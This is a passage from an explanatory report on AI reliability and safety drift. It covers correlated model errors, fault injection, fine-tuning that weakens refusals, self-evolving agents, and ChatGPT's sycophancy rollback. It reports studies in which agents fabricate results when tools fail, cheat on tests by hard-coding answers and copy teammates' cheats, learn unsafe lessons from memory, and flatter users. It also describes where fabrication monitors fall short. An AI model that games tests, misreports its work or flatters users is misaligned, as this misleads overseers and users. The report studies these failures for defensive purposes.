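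The individual versions were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the particular problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the work, and the pair published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the faults themselves and thought that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared failures.

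Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that parts fail independently when a system needs the extreme reliability of life-critical software, because the joint failures that matter are too rare to count.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work because of the high cost of writing a program several times. Language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, and people are experimenting with the idea again. Developers also use one model to check another, so it matters how often different models err on the same items.

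Different models' errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On some benchmarks, the answers matched 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

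Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The nine models came from seven families and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent of the items. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 percent of the time. These were hard items on which people also disagree, so a panel checking plainer facts might do better.

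The average correlation between pairs of models can still understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. No vote among those answers could score above 94.8 percent. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

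Choosing the second checker from another company seems the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models, which had to judge whether claims were true. For two checkers with the same miss rate *p* and an error correlation of *r*, their formula reduces to

joint miss rate = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

One set of measurements used small classifiers to read the models' internal activity. Pairing checkers from different model families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a different type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

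The formula shows that improving accuracy can reduce joint misses more than lowering correlation. Two checkers with a 5 percent miss rate jointly miss 1.96 percent at a correlation of 0.36 and 1.49 percent at 0.26. Halving each one's miss rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers the joint miss rate to 0.94 percent. A less accurate checker from another company could therefore be a poor replacement, even if its errors are less correlated. A refund cap in ordinary code probably offers more useful diversity, because it does not interpret the customer's message.

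Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both checkers about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. In one comparison, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false, and this test alone was enough to show that at least 11 percent were false. The test misses cases in which both checkers confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

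### Right once and right every time

A model can also give inconsistent answers, which ordinary accuracy scores don't show. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 sets of four close variants, and at least three of four people solved the original question in each set. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

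The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated that if these models tried each of the four variants four times, they would get all 16 answers right 86 percent of the time on average. If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, that would happen only about 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The calculated figure is higher because failures cluster on certain questions.

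Across all models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking again can reveal the inconsistent errors but not the consistent ones. Different models also got the same variants wrong. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the set's 89 wrong answers.

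The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The errors still matter for a shop that relies on photographs of damaged goods, because 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A larger reasoning budget raised the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 points on vision questions.

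### Smaller failures and faster repairs

Since some errors will get past every checker, designers also limit how far an error can spread. The shop could split its agent into two programs. One reads messages and photographs and fills in a form with an order number and a reason code. The other receives only the form and can pay refunds. A malicious instruction hidden in a photograph might still produce a false claim, but it could not pass a new bank account number to the second program, because the form has no field for one.

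Graceful degradation also requires designers to decide which functions the system can do without. A shop can stop paying refunds for a day, but a car on a motorway must keep steering, so it may need a simpler, verified controller to take over.

Availability, the share of time that a service is working, shows the value of fast recovery:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

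If the shop's agent runs for 1,000 hours between failures and each repair takes 10 hours, its availability is 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.0 percent. Cutting the repair to 1 hour raises availability to 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9 percent, and yearly downtime falls from about 87 hours to about 9. To match that with 10-hour repairs, the shop would have to make failures ten times rarer, which may be much harder than keeping a tested backup ready.

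Faster repair limits losses that build up while a fault lasts, such as a run of bad refunds, but it does not help with harm that nobody can undo. The agent still fails between eight and nine times a year. If one failure sends customers' home addresses to a stranger, restoring the service in an hour does not make the addresses private again. For irreversible actions, the control has to come before the action, by requiring human approval, imposing a delay or denying the agent permission.

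Recovery can also cause damage. If the refund tool pays a customer but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice. Engineers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and making the tool ignore repeats.

In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose evaluating AI systems with failure rates, the mean time between failures, and human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes in a task. They tried the framework on system status data from providers such as OpenAI. Such data are suited to measuring outages, but they would have shown the shop's agent as available throughout the date mix-up. To apply these measures to wrong answers, operators would have to decide what counts as a failure and check a sample of the agent's work.

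### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, operators cause a failure, such as a database outage, under controlled conditions instead of waiting for one. For an AI agent, a program usually sits between the agent and its tools and delays some of the tools' responses or replaces them with error messages or false data. Researchers then compare how the agent behaves with how it behaves when the tools work.

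Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected four kinds of fault into tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Six models ran 1,920 trials. They treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials, but did so in only 58.8 percent when the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. The 58.8 percent figure overstates how well they detect false data, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials with no fault.

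Models that reason at length before answering detected slightly fewer faults than their simpler counterparts. They changed their plans more often but did not recover more often. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference. *AgentCheck* (2026) shows a similar gap across five agent set-ups, which passed about 92 percent of tests on tool breakdowns and 48 percent of tests on poor data.

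When an agent misses a fault, continuing can be worse than stopping. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks and injected faults into their tools over 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 19 to 68 percent of runs ended correctly, and 6 to 26 percent ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Agents fabricated answers in 38 percent of runs with truncated data like this. When the system denied them access to a file, they mostly admitted that they could not finish.

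Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor in which a stronger model watched the agent's steps and ordinary code checked whether the figures in the agent's answer appeared in the tools' output. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. An earlier version, which used a model to judge whether answers were fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The code still accepts an answer that sums only half a table, because that sum appears in the tool's output. Catching that error requires an independent figure, such as the number of rows the table should contain.

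A larger model does not necessarily tolerate faults better. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with faults based on problem reports from 1,774 software projects that connect models to tools. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet agents still completed 88 to 97 percent of their runs, so counting completed runs would hardly have revealed the damage. In a comparison of only two models, both from one family, the larger kept no greater share of its score than the smaller.

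How a system's parts are arranged can matter more than which model it uses. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages within teams of agents. Teams with a flat structure completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, compared with about 3 percent for teams that worked in a sequence or a hierarchy. The flat teams did better mainly because the evidence that later agents needed still reached them by another route. On matched tasks, switching to a flat structure rescued 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5 percent. Recovery failed if the same fault affected every route, as with two guardrails that share a blind spot.

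### Measuring the recovery itself

Most of these experiments grade the final result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that recovery has to be measured during a run, because a final grade does not record when the run became unrecoverable or whether the agent missed a chance to save it.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) reports such measurements for agents that control a robot. It adapts three of Woods's four senses of resilience and tests ten control methods on 400 simulated household tasks.

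- Recovery cost measures rebound. It adds up the extra planning, movement and risk between a disruption and the return to acceptable work, relative to the work that remained.
- Stability measures how much a small change in the instructions or surroundings disturbs the agent's behaviour. A lower score is better.
- Stress capacity measures graceful extensibility. It is the highest level of stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the agent still performs acceptably.

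Reflexion and CoPAL completed almost the same share of tasks, 56.3 and 55.8 percent, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9. CoPAL also had the highest stress capacity, 0.85, while AgentEvolver had the lowest, 0.21, despite a fairly low recovery cost. No method led on every measure, and improving one measure could worsen another. For example, a change that helped agents finish more tasks under heavy stress raised their recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6.

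The calculation of stress capacity has a safety weakness because it can count an agent as coping even when the agent fails a minimum requirement. At each stress level, researchers express the agent's performance against each of several requirements as a ratio, where 1 means that it just meets the requirement. They average the lowest few ratios and subtract 1 to get a margin. If the two lowest are 1.4 for recovery cost and 0.8 for rule violations, the margin is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so the agent counts as coping although it breaks rules 25 percent more than the limit allows. The paper also defines a stricter check that uses only the lowest ratio, which seems better wherever a violation could hurt someone.

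All these tests use anticipated disturbances, so they reveal more about robustness than about how an agent would handle a real surprise. The metrics also leave out Woods's fourth sense of resilience, sustained adaptability, because it is hard to observe within a single run. An agent that copes with every injected fault today may have rewritten its memory and tools by next month, and the test results may then no longer apply.

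## How does learning after deployment weaken safety?

An agent that passes every fault test can still become less safe through its own learning, even if nobody attacks it. New training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. An agent may also learn from a misleading measure of success, repeat a past action where it does not fit, or copy another agent's bad example. Researchers have produced all of these effects, though mostly in short experiments.

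### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as asking how to rob a bank. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken these refusals even when the new data contained nothing harmful. They suggested catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it, according to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

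Cao and colleagues then tested this on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7 percent of the requests. After a short round of training on 1,600 examples of everyday or coding instructions, it complied with 34 to 59 percent, depending on the dataset and the run.

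The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of training data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 of the short runs on seven of the models. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random starting point typically changed compliance by about 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. A team that tests one fine-tuned model therefore cannot assume that the next will behave the same way, even with the same data and settings.

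The training method probably matters as well. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on medical questions weakened refusals in the same Llama model, though it did not in Cao's runs. After training on another general instruction set, the model refused only about 61 to 66 percent of harmful requests.

To find out what the models had lost, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the customer's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, however, many harmful requests looked more like harmless ones in versions with weakened refusals, and the probes typically missed 39 percent of harmful requests.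 The shift was larger in versions whose compliance had risen more.

So these models still carry the information that a request is harmful, but it no longer leads as reliably to a refusal. A probe can detect this information but can't prove that the model uses it. After 25 of the 200 training steps, the probes had already lost half of their usual separation at the point where the answer begins.

Refusal rates are an imperfect measure of harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models sometimes comply with a suspicious request but give a safe answer. In one small model, compliance rose during training while the share of harmful answers fell.

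### One refund becomes a rule

A company decides when to fine-tune a model, and it can test the result before release. A self-evolving agent may change after any conversation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October survey that draws on 683 papers, describe how this happens as a loop of six steps. Suppose the online shop's agent goes through the loop once:

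| Step | What happens in the shop |
|---|---|
| Observe | A customer writes that a £30 lamp arrived broken, and explains that their phone has no camera |
| Act | The agent pays a refund without the photograph that the shop normally requires |
| Get feedback | The customer gives five stars |
| Propose an update | The agent drafts a note: "Refund damaged goods at once, without a photograph" |
| Select | The agent compares this note with other possible updates and chooses it because of the high rating |
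| Commit | The note enters the shared memory, where the agent will find it in later cases |

In the survey's notation, the agent at time *t* consists of four parts, its weights Θ, memory *M*, tools *T* and workflow *W*:

*A*ₜ = (Θₜ, *M*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *W*ₜ)

The last step turns the old agent into a new one by applying the selected update *δ*:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*ₜ, *δ*)

The selection should depend on both an estimate of how useful the update is and evidence that it is permitted. The agent in this example considered only the usefulness estimate.

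The original refund was reasonable and the note contains nothing malicious, so a filter for harmful content would let the note through. But the note leaves out the reason for the exception. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless information can become unsafe when reuse gives it more persistence, authority or scope than it had when it was valid. Here the scope has grown from one customer to all customers, and the authority has grown because a record of what the agent once did has become an instruction. The five-star rating is evidence that the refund was useful, but it doesn't authorize the agent to change the shop's policy.

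The survey's framework, SAVER, traces such a change with five questions. Each letter stands for one of them:

- Substrate: where does the influence now sit? It sits in the shared memory.
- Adaptation: what operation changed it? The agent generalised from one case.
- Violation: which safety property failed? The note exceeded its proper scope and authority.
- Exposure: where does the failure become visible? Fraudulent claims reach the refund tool and succeed.
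- Response: what could contain it? Staff could review notes before the agent stores them, or stop the refund tool from obeying them.

SAVER organises evidence about a failure but does not prevent one. It is useful because the wrong payment and the wrong update may occur weeks apart. If the shop only blocks the payment, the note stays in memory.

The selection step went wrong because a customer rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the shop wants. Suppose 90 honest customers and 10 fraudsters claim refunds. If the agent pays everyone immediately, they all give five stars. If it asks for a photograph first, the honest customers give four stars and the fraudsters give one, so the average falls to (90 × 4 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 3.7. Paying immediately raises an honest customer's rating by one star and a fraudster's by four, so an agent that learns from these ratings has a stronger incentive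 to pay the fraudsters than the honest customers.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed a similar sequence in a simulation. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversation and stored the feedback. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test questions. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with good ratings.

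The timing suggests a cause but does not prove it, and the test had only ten questions. Simulated customers can also reward worse behavior than real ones would. One prompt that Shao and colleagues published tells a simulated customer to give a high score only if the agent lies about a product.

### Misevolution in four parts of an agent

Shao and colleagues call self-improvement that causes unintended harm "misevolution." They tested existing methods that agents use to change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow, and measured safety after each kind of change.

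| What changed | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models trained on tasks that they had generated themselves | Safety scores fell in every model |
| Memory | A coding agent stored lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work | Refusals of harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and attack success rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent |
| Tools the agent wrote | Eight models each wrote tools for 25 tasks, then faced similar but riskier tasks | 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely on average |
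| Tools from outside | Six models read 371 copies of public software projects with malicious code hidden in them | The most careful model refused only 7.3 percent |
| Workflow | A program spent 20 rounds optimising an agent's steps for coding tests | Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and attack success rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent |

Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out. The memory test used only 160 requests for malicious code, so the percentages represent small counts. Refusals fell from 159 to 87, while successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 requests ended in neither a refusal nor a success. Successful attacks therefore rose by 32, much less than the drop of 72 in refusals, but the increase is still serious.

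One of the agents that changed their weights operates a computer. Before its extra training, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards it did neither, although the training had focused on practical computer tasks.

For a second memory test, the researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past experiences, three successful and three failed, followed by a new request. In one case, reassurance had worked well with earlier patients, and the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave unsafe answers in more than 60 percent of cases, but no model gave an unsafe answer without the memories.

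This shows that a biased memory can mislead a capable model. We can't use the result to estimate how often ordinary work creates such a memory, because the researchers chose the experiences by hand and made the unsafe lesson easy to draw. The 40 cases, from four fields, also don't represent the range of jobs that agents do.

In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) reported results on 40 such cases for 11 newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for four of these models, without and with the memories.

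| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Each field has ten cases, so one different answer changes a figure by 10 percentage points. The service results show the effect of memory much more clearly than the sales results, because ten of the 11 models already answered 40 to 80 percent of the sales cases unsafely without memory. In service, the same ten models went from answering 10 percent or less of the cases unsafely without memory to at least 90 percent with it.

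Newer models were not safer as a group, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in every case. Liu and colleagues also added a warning to the prompt. This cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100 percent to zero but had no effect in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the warning.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

The 40 cases contain rewards for bad behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without such rewards. The agents collected memories only from harmless tasks, such as ordinary web browsing and housework in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful requests.

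Attack success rose for all seven models in all three tests, by about 2 to 14 points, even though the models' weights never changed. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17 to 23 percent in one web test, so its perfect record on the 40 cases did not extend to a different kind of memory.

Longer prompts can make models perform worse, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether length explained the result by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In the web test, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 37 percent of the time with neither addition, 51 percent with the memories and 38 percent with the extra instructions. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the memories. Retrieving more memories for each task also raised the success rate further.

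In the cases where a safe response had become unsafe, the researchers found that the agents' memories were mostly about how to act. A note on lighting a stove helps an agent make dinner, but it also helps with a request to start a fire. Few memories of harmless work include a reason to stop. In the shop, an agent could collect thousands of notes about paying refunds correctly and almost none about the cases it should have refused.

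Part of the increase, though, came from agents performing better rather than becoming less cautious. Some had failed at a harmful task because they wrote their commands in the wrong format, and the memories corrected this. In the household test, such cases made up 18 to 39 percent of the changes from safe to unsafe, depending on the model.

Storing refusals as well as successes reduced the harm but also made agents refuse more harmless requests, so they completed fewer ordinary tasks. For example, if a shop fills its agent's memory with fraud cases, honest customers might have trouble getting refunds.

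Feedback can push the memory further in the wrong direction. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave nine models memories that mixed correct and misleading advice, then asked each model three rounds of related questions. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. Unsafe responses rose from about 75 percent in the first round to 87.8 percent in the third. Without that feedback, they rose from 75.9 to 80.1 percent. (The paper gives a first-round average of 71.6 percent for the runs with feedback, but the results for the individual models average 75.4.)

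The starting figures are very high because the researchers built the misleading memories for the test in advance. On tasks that used tools, two models did roughly as badly without memory as with it. Memory mattered more for questions that asked for advice, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers in the first round was 27 percent without memory and 67 percent with it.

### Reused tools and workflows

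A memory influences what an agent chooses to do, whereas a stored tool can repeat a mistake without the agent reconsidering it. Shao and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive into a given folder. The archive in the second task could contain a file name designed to overwrite a system file elsewhere on the computer. A tool that doesn't check file names would work for the first archive, but reusing it on the second could overwrite the system file.

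Some stored tools were flawed from the start. Others were sound, but the agent reused them without a check that the new task required. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and telephone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in the patients' ages and postcodes, which together can identify people. This fits Chen's argument about scope, since the tool's list of private details was probably good enough for its original purpose.

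Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on newer models. When agents reused their own tools, between 24 and 56 percent of the riskier tasks ended unsafely. When they took in outside projects with hidden malicious code, 82 to 95 percent of the attacks succeeded. The study compares these results with a rate of zero before self-evolution, but an agent that has not stored or downloaded a tool cannot fail in this way. A more informative baseline would be how often agents produce unsafe tools when they write a new one for each risky task.

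A reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe cut the attack success rate from 95 to 3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86 to 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88 to 87 percent for Kimi K2. The first two models could evidently detect many of the dangers but did not check for them without the reminder. It would help to know how many safe projects the reminder led the models to reject.

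Workflows can make an agent less safe even when each step looks sensible. In Shao's experiment, the optimiser produced a workflow that wrote three answers and then combined them or picked the best. This workflow favoured detailed answers over sketches, which is often right for ordinary programming, but when asked for malicious software it chose a working attack over a harmless simulation. The optimiser had improved the workflow for coding tests that contained no such requests, so its score did not penalise the loss of safety.

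### Cheating spreads between agents

AI agents can also learn from each other through a shared record of past work, and something like the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA can then happen among them within minutes.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in November with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent could obey and fail the faulty test, or cheat by hard-coding the wrong answer needed to pass it.

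Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Even without a bad example to copy, 33 percent of team members cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The rule against cheating still applied, but agents learned from this sentence what the system rewarded. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading it. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents cheated with an empty file.

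Agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied the approach. A rejected cheat still shows a way to pass the test, which none of the honest examples do. Agents also copied the same code more often when it was labeled "accepted". This suggests that they copied partly because they had found a solution and partly because they took acceptance as permission.

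The result depends heavily on the model. Four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open ones also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials with such an example. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so neither company's models reliably avoid this behavior.

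Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and placed a cheater in each to see how far one cheat could spread. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12 percent. In a separate experiment on teams, warnings worked much less well once a record had marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was marked this way, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

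Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. One bad example can therefore spread quickly through shared work and still have little effect on the next task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts.

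Agents can also learn caution from one another. Liu and colleagues let agents rewrite their own core instructions during 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. Fewer attacks succeeded than before on all four, though for two models the difference was a single attack. The improvement may have come from the site's many popular posts about security, since what agents learn from a community depends on what its members write and approve.

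### From short experiments to long deployments

Small losses could add up over a long deployment, as with the shop's guardrail. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar calculation for an agent that loses 1 percent of its compliance with safety rules in each generation of updates. After 50 generations, the agent would keep about 60 percent (0.99⁵⁰) of its original compliance.

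That calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and nobody corrects the agent, but the measured rates were not constant. Shao and colleagues found that the safety of two models declined gradually over 200 steps of self-training, while their refund agent changed suddenly after 60 rounds. In Zhao's experiments, attack success rose early and then mostly levelled off without returning to its starting point. Safety declined further in some longer runs of about 800 steps. If a 1 percent loss per generation stopped after ten generations, the agent would keep about 90 percent of its compliance, so the total loss depends heavily on whether the decline continues.

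Researchers also disagree about whether learning naturally works against safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". Chen and colleagues more cautiously describe drift as a possible result of selection that ignores safety, and do not assume that usefulness and safety always conflict. In the shop, unchecked refunds earn higher ratings because the ratings leave out the cost of fraud. If the measure of success included that cost, the agent could learn to require the photograph. But reports of fraud arrive much later than ratings, if at all.

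An agent that serves 1,000 customers a day could pass 800 learning steps on its first day. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of work with real customers, while staff corrected its memory and suppliers replaced its model. Staff corrections could slow or reverse the drift, but customers could speed it up, because some will discover what the agent has learned and return to exploit it.

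## What went wrong when live products learned from their users?

Two companies have published accounts of training models on users' reactions. OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of ChatGPT in April 2025, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has updated its coding model from users' behaviour as often as every five hours, and the model learned two ways to avoid bad scores.

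### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to praise its users or agree with them more than the facts justify. It matters most when a model has many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Most of them used GPT-4o, the default model at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated that model. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in a single version. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each response on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The relative weights of these signals shaped what the model learned.

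The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased sycophancy further.

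In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They give a simpler cause, which is that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. They also report that the company chose the update, known internally as HH, from many candidates after it did well on almost every check.

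| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could cause | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
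| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff judged how the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |

None of the formal checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. A competitor, Anthropic, had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, managers knew that experienced testers were uneasy and released the update because users liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

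The failure and the repair took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to roll out the update, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, users complained of absurd flattery. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.
- Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly.
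- On Monday 28 April, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

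### When two rewards compete

OpenAI has not published its reward weights, but invented numbers can show how a combination of acceptable changes could tip a model into flattery. Suppose the model can give two replies about the cereal cafe. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

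honest = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering = 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two are equal when 0.7*w* = 0.3, so the preference flips once approval has more than 3/7 (about 43 percent) of the weight.

Now suppose that three teams each propose a change that moves 15 percent of the weight from the primary signal to approval.

| Changes adopted | Weight of approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Honest reply's lead |
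|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.560 | 0.195 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.710 | 0.620 | 0.090 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0.665 | 0.680 | −0.015 |

The honest reply stays ahead after any one or two of the changes. Each change on its own would pass a test that records only which reply wins, but a model that combines all three would fail it. Tracking the honest reply's shrinking lead would have given a warning much earlier. That lead is the kind of distance to the boundary that Rasmussen wanted people to see.

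### Did OpenAI's changes work?

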